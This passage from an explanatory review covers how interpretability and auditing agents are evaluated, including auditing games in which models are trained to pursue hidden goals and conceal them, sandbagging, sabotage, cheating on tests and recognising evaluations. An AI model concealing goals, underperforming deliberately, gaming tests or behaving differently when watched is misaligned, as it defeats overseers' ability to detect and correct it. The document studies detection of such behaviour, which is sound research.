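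The agent's extra work sometimes produced better explanations. Delphi described one feature as responding to the preposition "on", whereas the agent correctly described it as responding to nouns related to television. Parkhamchuk and Payne also found the agent's explanations shorter and easier to read than Delphi's, but the average scores don't reflect either advantage.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that all three methods may already score close to the best that the features allow. A sparse autoencoder can split one concept across several features or mix several concepts in one, and no short description will fit the resulting features. In support of this, the best scores fell from 91.6% for features that respond mostly to a single token to 76.7% for those with the most scattered activity.

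The experts' results are poor evidence for a ceiling, though. If the features were the limit, careful experts should have scored about as well as the other methods, and they scored 14 points below the agent. The researchers also wrote a simple script that tried several strategies for each feature and kept the explanation with the highest score. It beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the highest possible score. (Some of the script's advantage may be luck, since it kept the best of several noisy results.)

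The scorer may be a bigger problem than the features. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did all the scoring, and a stronger model might have handled the qualifications in the experts' explanations. Haiku also wrote the explanations for Delphi and the agent, so their style may have been easier for it to apply. The experts may also have been wrong about some features. Scoring the same explanations with a different model would help separate these possibilities.

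Noise is another concern with only 27 features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. When they reworded the explanations without changing the meaning, fuzzing reached only 0.24 and 0.27 on two models. Detection reached 0.82 and 0.93 on that test, but fell to 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew a different random sample of passages. Average scores were much steadier than the scores of individual features. The 2.2-point gap between Delphi and the agent is therefore too small to rank them, especially as each scored higher on 13 features. The experts' much larger shortfall is harder to attribute to chance.

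### Agreement with human experts

Another way to test an agent is to give it a problem that experts have already solved and compare its answer with theirs. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task inside a model. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from one token to another.

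One well-studied circuit helps GPT-2 Small, an early language model, continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The published explanation sorts the circuit's attention heads into six groups. One group, the "name mover" heads, copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence, and another keeps the name movers from copying the name that appears twice.

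Haklay and colleagues tested their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, on six published circuits. These ranged from a circuit that completes acronyms (8 attention heads) to one that tracks which object is in which box (64 heads). For each circuit, the agent got 20 example prompts and a list of the components, but not the published explanation. It investigated each component separately. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, without running more experiments.

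To compare the agent's results with the published work, the researchers had GPT-5 match each of the agent's descriptions to a published one and counted how often it chose correctly. They also measured how many components the agent had put in the same groups as the experts.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed. As a baseline, the researchers gave Claude a fixed set of results from the same tools and had it write each description in one go. The baseline couldn't plan experiments or follow up on results, but it did about as well as the agent, and neither consistently matched the experts.

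The tie might mean that the agent's experiments added nothing, or that the comparison couldn't detect what they added. Haklay and colleagues found several problems with using published answers as the standard.

Some of the published labels are doubtful. Earlier researchers had labeled one head in Pythia-160M, another small model, a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label came from a study of sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the head may behave more regularly there. Still, an agent that reported the inconsistency would lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

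The circuit that tracks objects in boxes has a similar problem. According to the published explanation, 40 of its heads fetch the correct object. When Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples, 28 of the heads attended most to the correct object less than half the time, and one did so in only 2% of cases. But few of the heads seemed to work against the right answer. For every head, replacing its output with one from a different prompt made the correct object noticeably more likely in at most 18% of cases. "Fetching the correct object" may therefore be a good description of the heads' combined effect but a poor one of many individual heads.

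Comparing final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. For one name mover head, the agent tried sentences about companies as well as people, and concluded that the head works only with human names. The one-shot system couldn't have run that test. But the judge only had to choose the closest of the published descriptions, so this detail could not improve the agent's score. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and refine a hypothesis a key advantage. They didn't measure whether this ability made the agent's extra claims more accurate, and the claim about human names could be wrong.

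### Recalling the published answer

The agent may also have memorized some of the answers. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the Mary and John circuit without giving it any experimental results. Claude listed the groups of heads, what each group does and the exact positions of many heads in the network, including all three name mover heads. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

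Claude could recall the published findings when asked, but nothing in its behaviour during the investigation made this obvious. It never mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, and its answers weren't perfect. A reader of the transcripts could easily have concluded that the agent had worked everything out from its experiments.

A model can also guess an explanation well without remembering the published one. Claude said it didn't recognise the circuit that tracks which object is in which box, but from a single example it outlined a method broadly similar to the published one: link each object to its box, store the link, look up the box in the question and copy out the object. Researchers have studied only a few circuits in this much detail, and many of them contain similar parts, so an informed guess is often close.

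Recall seems to be less of a problem in some other fields. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), researchers gave agents anonymised data and materials from published studies and asked them to name the original papers. The agents succeeded less than 10% of the time overall, which suggests that they reproduced the results mainly by analysing the materials. But this test only measures whether an agent can identify a paper, and Claude's outline of the boxes circuit shows that a model can come close to a published finding without recognising its source.

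To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues added noise to the results of its tools. They shuffled each set of results and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

result shown = (1 − *α*) × original + *α* × shuffled.

The agent receives the true results at *α* = 0 and only noise at *α* = 1. If it were only repeating the published answer from memory, the noise should make little difference. On the Mary and John circuit, both the agent and the one-shot system got much worse once *α* rose above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain their performance.

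Below *α* = 0.7 the noise made little difference. The systems may have relied on memory, or they may have been able to see the real pattern through the noise. In one of the agent's investigations, a name mover head gave 81% of its attention to the recipient, Joseph. At *α* = 0.7, Joseph would still get about 24%, and some random token would get about 57%. In a single prompt, the random token would look more important. Over ten prompts, though, if each shuffle were different, the false peak would move around while the recipient kept getting extra attention, so a careful analyst could still find the pattern.

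The test also can't rule out that an agent combines memory with evidence. An agent that remembers what a head does needs only weak evidence to reach the right answer, and might drop that answer when the data become meaningless. Its performance would then fall at high noise levels even though memory had helped it at lower ones. One way to avoid this problem is to give agents a target whose answer has never been published, such as a model with an implanted behaviour.

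### Scoring the groups without expert answers

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't use the experts' explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should hardly change the model's output. A head's KQ weights determine which tokens it attends to, and its OV weights determine what information it copies from them. The researchers swap each set separately and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change.

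Let *P* be the probabilities of each possible next token before a swap, *Q* the probabilities afterwards, and *A* the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *A*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *A*),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero if the swap changes nothing. The distance between two heads is the average for the two swaps:

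dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ(*h*₁, *h*₂) + √JSD_OV(*h*₁, *h*₂)).

The researchers calculated this for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 examples of the task. They then gave each grouping a silhouette score, which measures whether heads are closer to their own group than to others. If a head's average distance is *a* to the rest of its group and *b* to the nearest other group, its score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). For example, the score is about 0.67 when *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3. The grouping's score is the average over all its heads and can range from −1 to 1.

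| Task | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

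The agent's groups were better than random ones on every task, but on average they never beat the experts' groups. Its results varied a lot between runs, and its best grouping of the acronym heads scored nearly twice as high as the experts'. On the boxes circuit, even its best grouping scored far below the experts'. The doubtful labels for that circuit can't fully explain why the agent disagreed with the published answer, because the experts' groups also scored better on a measure that ignores labels.

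All these scores are low for a scale that goes up to 1. The experts' groups for the colour task scored 0.02, so the heads were hardly closer to their own group than to the next closest one. Either those groups don't reflect distinct jobs or the swap measures them badly. For instance, two heads in different layers might do the same job but not be interchangeable, because each depends on the form its input takes in its own layer.

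The measure tests only how the agent grouped the heads. An agent that grouped them correctly would get the same score even if it described their job wrongly or had remembered the groups from a published paper. The method covers only attention heads, so the researchers left out a sixth circuit that relies heavily on other components. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts, but in the Pythia-160M task scores and agreement were almost unrelated. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found. The method could help a researcher choose between several runs of the same agent.

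### Whether a person can use the explanation

Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as the improvement it makes to people's predictions:

usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

To measure an explanation's usefulness, researchers would show it to some people, ask everyone to predict what the model will do with new inputs, and compare the two groups. If 70% of predictions are right with the explanation and 60% without it, the score is 0.1. Barez and colleagues warn that such studies are expensive, and that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but meaningless to experts in other fields.

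Asking people whether an explanation is helpful doesn't measure whether it is correct. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. Half of them saw a chart, based on the model's activations, that predicted how empathetic, honest or flattering the chatbot would be. This group rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and trusted their chatbot more than the other group did. But they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, and they didn't revise their instructions more often.

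The study tested a display without an agent to explain it or answer questions. It also didn't measure whether the chart made people's predictions more accurate, because participants predicted the chatbot's traits before they saw the chart. Their predictions differed systematically from the chart's values for 11 of 15 traits, and people generally expected more empathy and honesty than the chart showed. But the chart's values are estimates from activations, and some are better than others. In the researchers' checks, the value for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, was only weakly related to how strongly the instructions called for it.

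The same kind of prediction test could settle part of the disagreement over the explanations that Parkhamchuk and Payne collected. People could read either Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", or the expert's longer one, and then predict which new passages will activate the feature. If the longer one helped them more, its low detection score would reflect a weakness in the scorer. If people also predicted worse with it, the expert's explanation would be more complete than Delphi's but less useful to the person who has to act on it.

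## How often agents find behaviour hidden in a model

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a behaviour into a target model, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. Because the researchers chose the behaviour, they can grade the investigators' answers. The investigators start as a worried developer would, with a whole model and no particular feature to explain.

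People played the first of these auditing games. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), a human team later looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. None of ten detection methods reliably identified them. Most other results come from agents working alone, though in one game a researcher worked with an agent.

### A game for human teams

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave four teams a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal concerning reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the model's training. It first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 things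 that reward models supposedly prefer, such as recipes with chocolate. Further training then taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why it did so.

The target's dozens of odd habits therefore all came from one goal, which was to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly. To win, a team had to find that goal, not just notice a habit such as the chocolate. Three of the four teams found it.

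Four teams are too few for a useful success rate. If many more teams had played, the share that won could plausibly have been anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people can't play again once they know the answer, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful result.

### Anthropic's investigator agent

An agent can play the same game many times because it starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. In July 2025, Anthropic had an investigator agent play the game. The agent could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, and it won 13% of its runs.

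Anthropic found that the agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, which is easy to do when the target has so many odd habits. An agent that first notices the model recommending bottled water can spend the rest of its run confirming that habit, and never investigate what it has in common with the habit involving chocolate.

To offset this, Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent collect their findings in an outer loop. The win rate rose to 42%. If each run wins 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of *n* runs wins is 1 − 0.87ⁿ, which is 50% for five runs and 75% for ten. The outer agent still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, or piece it together from runs that each found only part of it.

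Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so the agent may do worse on other targets. The results also don't show how agents compare with people, because there were few teams and the agents sometimes lost track of their own work during a long investigation, which Anthropic says a person wouldn't do.

Winning the game depended heavily on the training data. Anthropic found that searching that data and using interpretability tools were key to winning. The sparse autoencoder that proved useful had also been trained on the invented documents. A developer investigating a real problem may have no such documents to find.

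Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried the game without them. They used a new white-box tool, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of the target model. One copy turns a list of activations *h* into a written explanation *z*, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

‖*h* − rebuilt(*z*)‖²,

so explanations that preserve more of the information in *h* score better. In a typical winning run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the tool to the answer and read that this was an example of "known reward model biases".

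Anthropic's summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents using this tool, without access to training data, found the hidden behaviour 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text found features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the goal that connected them. The natural language autoencoder's explanations often include invented details.

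These agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than the 2025 agent could use. The researchers chose it because it had no knowledge of the original game. They also changed the agent's software and the grading, so the 12% to 15% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 13%.

Early assumptions still misled the stronger agent. When it could search all the training data, it looked mainly at the later stages because it expected bad behaviour to come from them. Agents that could search only the early data did better, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

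### AuditBench

Testing an agent on a single target can't show whether it is good at finding hidden behaviour in general. *AuditBench* used 14 behaviours, which range from flattering every user to favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers implanted each behaviour in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by training some on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it.

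Many of the copies revealed the behaviour when asked. The document-trained models did so on about 51% of test prompts, and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to reveal it. The milder method showed them only good answers. The stronger one, called KTO, also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour, and it lowered the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways to implant them and two ways to conceal them gave 56 target models.

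The investigator agent ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most settings it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target in each of 13 settings, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

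| Added to ordinary chat | Type of tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with scaffolding | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with scaffolding | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with scaffolding | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

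The three best tools all take the target out of its usual role. In text completion, the target continues raw text with no chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's answer, and the target has to continue from them. "Scaffolding" means that another language model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them and returns the results, so the agent doesn't have to think of the prompts itself.

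User sampling, in which the target model writes the user's side of the conversation, worked especially well on models that praise everything an Anthropic researcher shows them and treat everyone else normally. An agent that never mentions Anthropic won't see this behaviour. The target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated staff from different companies. On models with the milder concealment training, the agent with scaffolded user sampling found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one.

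The overall rates combine very different results. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. A tool that prompts a model to continue a document can easily bring out behaviour the model learned from documents, so the best result in the table depends a lot on how the researchers implanted the behaviours.

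The agent succeeded least often on the conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, in 22.2% of runs across all the settings. With nine of the 12 added tools, it did worse on these models than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder concealment training. They made little difference on conversation-trained models with the same milder training, and lowered the rate by nearly four points on both groups with the stronger training.

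Sparse autoencoders did help with one model that argued against AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it found the behaviour in 8 of 16, because features for regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But with each of two scaffolded black-box tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

### The tool-to-agent gap

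*AuditBench* also tested the tools without an agent, by running each one on a target and having a language model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Several tools that did well on this test did not help the agent that used them. The paper calls this the tool-to-agent gap and identifies three causes.

Agents often underuse good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed some behaviours in the document-trained models, but agents with the plain version found them in only about 15% of runs. Agents also used tools badly. When prefilling, they often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway, which doesn't push it out of its usual role. Scaffolding makes these choices for the agent, which closes much of the resulting gap between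 what the tools can reveal and what agents find.

A noisy tool can also draw an agent away from a method that works. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give the target a chance to commit dramatic sabotage, which few AuditBench behaviours resemble. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation. As a result, agents with Petri found a behaviour involving animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for chat alone. Petri helped with models that agree with users' mistakes, where the agent's successes rose from 17 to 41. Honesty steering had no such benefit overall. It made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents pursued those instead.

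Even with good evidence, an agent may not form the right hypothesis. One hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is very close to the behaviour. The agents then asked the target general questions about puzzles and code, but never gave it an impossible problem. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents reported that it was flattering the user.

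In the game that a researcher and an agent played together, the agent's overall report also missed two of the three saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues generated about 2,100 transcripts per model with their version of Petri, and the agent's summaries of single transcripts nearly always identified the sabotage. The agent then left this evidence out of the overall report, probably because so many other transcripts showed unrelated odd behaviour.

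### Newer tools

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make models describe their own hidden behaviour. They trained hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, and trained one small set of extra weights that made every copy describe what it had learned. Someone can attach the same weights to a new copy and ask it about its own behaviour.

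With this adapter, the standard AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but the current version of *AuditBench* gives 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, so the improvement may be only about one percentage point. The tool-to-agent gap remains, as the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models (89%), though an agent has to pick these out from the incorrect ones. On a copy of the target with the reward-model goal, the adapter's descriptions revealed 16 of the 52 habits and never mentioned the goal.

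*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved honesty steering tool had success rates of about 83% to 91% on AuditBench's document-trained models, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original tool. The new tool calculates the steering direction from different examples and applies it differently. AuditBench's poor result for honesty steering therefore applies only to the implementation it tested. The new rates are close to those of scaffolded text completion on the same models, but they don't cover the harder, conversation-trained models.

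These gains came from tools, and a stronger investigator might gain more. *AuditBench* says that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable, and models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 are now available. The reward-model game is a reason for caution, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never won it without either the training data or the new white-box tool.

### Ten guesses

An AuditBench run counts as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses is right. A 58% success rate means the right answer was on the list in 58% of runs, and a person would still have to pick it out. If only one guess on each successful list was right and the person chose at random, they would be right in about 6% of all runs. Someone who read the transcripts or ran a few more prompts should do much better, but the benchmark tested agents alone and didn't measure how much better.

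Some of the other guesses may correctly describe behaviour that Llama already had before the researchers trained it. An agent gets no credit for reporting this behaviour.

Every AuditBench target has a hidden behaviour, and the agent has to make its guesses whatever it finds, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm about a clean model. The game that Treutlein and colleagues ran included two clean models. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model. One of the clean models had caused some concern by giving a clearly false report while it was supposed to be monitoring another system. These results are encouraging, but they come from one person's judgement of five models.

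### What "nothing found" is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden behaviour, and an agent that detects 42% of such behaviours investigates and finds nothing. If the agent never raises false alarms, the chance falls to about 6%. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden behaviour, and the agent would miss 58 of them. The 900 clean models would also pass, so 58 of the 958 models that passed would have a hidden behaviour.

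In general, if *p* is the chance of a hidden behaviour beforehand, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the rate of false alarms on clean models, then

chance after finding nothing = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

With *p* = 10% and *f* = 0, the published rates give these results:

| Detection rate | Source of the rate | Chance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | Anthropic's 2025 agent, single run | 8.8% |
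| 22.2% | AuditBench's hardest targets, average of all settings | 8.0% |
| 42% | Anthropic's 2025 agents with the outer loop | 6.1% |
| 58.0% | AuditBench's best tool, all targets | 4.5% |

At these rates, if an agent finds no hidden behaviour, the developer should only slightly lower their estimate of the chance that the model has one. To bring that chance down to 1%, the agent would have to detect about 91% of hidden behaviours.

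The 10% is only an example, and the assumption of no false alarms is generous. If 30% of clean models were wrongly flagged, only 630 of the 900 would pass. With 42% detection, 58 of the 688 models that passed would have hidden behaviour, or 8.4%. The two AuditBench rates are also generous, because they count a run as a success when one of ten guesses is right.

Repeating the investigation may help a lot or hardly at all. Suppose the agent has a 22.2% chance of finding each hidden behaviour in every run. Ten runs that all found nothing would then reduce the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 0.9%. But the average detection rate would also be 22.2% if the agent always found the same 22.2% of behaviours and never found the rest. In that case, the chance would still be 8% after ten runs, or a hundred. AuditBench's results fall between these two cases. With chat alone,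 the agent nearly always found the animal welfare behaviour and rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. A developer would probably learn more from a second investigation with a different tool than from another run of the same one.

The calculation also assumes that an agent detects real hidden behaviours as often as it detects implanted ones.

### Implanted behaviours and real ones

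Implanted behaviours may be easier to find because the narrow training that creates them tends to change a small part of the model in a recognisable way. *AuditBench* warns that a behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model. Its target models also differ from real products in that they answer as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

The training can also damage a model in ways that make some tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. On average, the models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality. Their written reasoning scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means it was indistinguishable from the original's. Wang and colleagues then trained the same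 rules into fresh copies with a gentler method that shows the model pairs of better and worse answers. The new copies were closer to the original on both measures.

The logit lens tended to become more useful for working out the rule where the gentler training did most to restore general ability. In a second set of 19 models, it again worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A white-box tool may therefore do poorly partly because the target model is damaged. But training on invented documents also left traces in the activations of some of these models that made the behaviour too easy to find. These two effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger in AuditBench.

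Wang and colleagues suggest repairing a target by mixing its weights with those of the original model:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original + *q* × trained.

A lower *q* makes the target more natural but weakens the implanted behaviour, so researchers have to look for a value that keeps the target natural enough and the behaviour strong enough.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, compared implanted behaviours with some that nobody had planted. Their method trains a small share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. The measure is

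recovered share = behaviour after limited training / behaviour after full training.

The method distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from the model they came from. Kane and colleagues had left out models that didn't show their implanted behaviour clearly enough, so implanting a behaviour may not make it strong enough for a fair test.

Kane and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Other researchers had found this behaviour with a large automated search for prompts. When Kane and colleagues trained only 5% of the weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found. This unplanted behaviour was therefore close to the surface, much like the implanted ones. But Kane and colleagues already knew what to test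 for, whereas an investigator agent would first have to think of the behaviour. They also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

A behaviour that has been in a model from the start may be harder to find than one added later. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. When they added the behaviour after training their adapter, the model described it in 22% of answers for one behaviour and 26% for the other. When they trained the adapter on a model that already had the behaviour, the rates fell to 8% and 10%.

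A real target might also recognise an audit and behave well until it is over. Anthropic applied its natural language autoencoder to Claude during a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding. In 16% of cases, the explanations suggested that Claude had represented the situation as a test, although it never wrote this, compared with under 1% in ordinary use. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train the saboteurs in their game to hide or to notice tests, which they list as a limitation.

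Agents and their tools have also found behaviours that nobody planted. One of Anthropic's 2025 agents found the "spiritual bliss" attractor in Claude Opus 4, a tendency for some long conversations to drift into spiritual themes. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Output from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had wrongly identified the user as a native speaker of that language. This led Anthropic's researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. These cases show that the methods can work on real behaviours, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from them without a full list of the behaviours there were to find.

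## Explaining the findings to a person

A developer can read an accurate report and still come away with a false belief. Suppose an assistant correctly finds that switching off feature 4012 removes most of the bottled-water recommendations from a chatbot's answers about hiking. The assistant tested only hiking, but the developer believes the fix works for every topic and releases the chatbot with the feature switched off. A wrong explanation may also convince the developer if it comes with a feature number, a chart and a fluent summary.

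These failures add to those of the investigation. If 80% of an assistant's findings are right and readers correctly understand 80% of those, only 64% of its findings are both right and correctly understood. All the evidence on how well people understand such explanations comes from people using other AI tools, such as chat interfaces that explain loan decisions, rather than interpretability assistants.

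### Conversation as a method

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Been Kim, Neel Nanda and three colleagues at Google DeepMind propose making explanation itself the method. In "agentic interpretability", a language model and its user each build a picture of the other over a long conversation. The model takes the initiative, for example by clearing up a confusion the user hasn't noticed. Its picture of the user can be as simple as remembering that they said they knew nothing about gravitational waves. Kim and colleagues argue that without such a picture, the model has to guess what needs explaining, and will succeed only through luck or by saying too much.

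Kim and colleagues contrast learning about a model through conversation with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals. Activation patching, for instance, produces a result that other researchers can examine and dispute, and a thorough study of a circuit is meant to account for everything the circuit does. A conversation can miss an important behaviour because neither side brings it up, but it might teach people concepts they don't yet have. Earlier research taught chess grandmasters ideas taken from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk, work out what a player already understands and set puzzles slightly beyond the player's current understanding.

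The person's replies become part of the method, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two developers who talk to the same chatbot may get different explanations because one asked about heat and the other about advertising, whereas researchers who patch the same component on the same prompts should get the same number. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to reproduce results and isolate causes. Language models can stand in for the person while researchers develop a method, but Kim and colleagues still want the final test to involve people.

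Nobody can measure a person's picture of a model directly, so they propose two substitutes. One, as in Barez and colleagues' definition of usefulness, is whether the person can predict what the model will do with new inputs. The other is whether the person can now improve the model. Let *f* be some property of an input *x* and the model's output, such as whether the answer avoids recommending bottled water. If *M* is the original and *M*′ the version the person produces, the improvement is

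average of *f*(*x*, *M*′(*x*)) − average of *f*(*x*, *M*(*x*)),

where higher values of *f* are better and *M*′ may not differ too much from *M* in other ways.

Predicting a model's behavior is a better test of understanding than improving the model. A developer could improve the chatbot by retraining it on answers that never mention bottled water, without learning why it made the recommendations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but respond that improving a system is a practical goal and concrete evidence of understanding.

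### When the model may deceive

All this depends on the model cooperating. Kim and colleagues say that their approach may not work for a model that deceives successfully, and that inspective methods may be better for high-stakes work, including audits for hidden goals. They see a chance to catch up in understanding advanced models now, while most don't consistently show severe deception.

Nanda's view is more reserved than the paper's. He has written that the idea is mainly Kim's and that he doesn't plan to work on it. He doubts that its comparative strength lies in interpreting potentially deceptive models, which is one of his main goals. He also worries that models that understand human psychology better would be better at deceiving people. But he thinks researchers should ask the model first, because he and his colleagues often solve a problem with careful prompting alone.

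For a model that might lie, Kim and colleagues suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers change the model's activations while questioning it, then compare its account with what they changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence it doesn't control. But an honest model might also fail this test. Kim and colleagues note that models often don't know why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can't state the rules of their own grammar. A contradiction would therefore show that the explanation is unreliable, but not that the model was lying.

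An interpretability assistant avoids part of this problem because it is separate from the target. A target with a secret can still lie to the assistant, but it doesn't write the report. However, Barez cites evidence that models trained to explain their own computations explain them better than outside models do. The developer also has to trust two steps instead of one, since the experiments may give misleading results, and the assistant may misdescribe them. Misdescriptions are easier to catch if the assistant keeps its results, because anyone can compare them with the report. When a target only talks about itself, there are no such results to check.

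Keeping the experiments on file makes the findings easier to reproduce. The assistant can explain the same result differently to an engineer and a lawyer, and a third person can check that both explanations are based on the same numbers.

### A doctor asks why

Barez's research agenda, from the University of Oxford, uses an example to show what an explanation would require when the reader isn't an interpretability researcher. A family doctor enters a patient's symptoms into an AI system, which suggests iron deficiency. The doctor senses something is wrong and asks why the system suggested it. An agent investigates and answers that the system linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because the condition is common at that age. The doctor knows the assumption fails for this patient's group and tells the agent, which permanently changes the system and tests the change.

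To answer the doctor, the agent must first work out what the relevant parts of the system represent. A component that is active for "patient age 72" might represent age, or it might represent medical risk in general. The agent could compare the component's activity for young patients with many risk factors and elderly patients with few. If it confuses the two, it will mislead the doctor, and a later attempt to remove age bias will also damage the system's legitimate assessment of risk.

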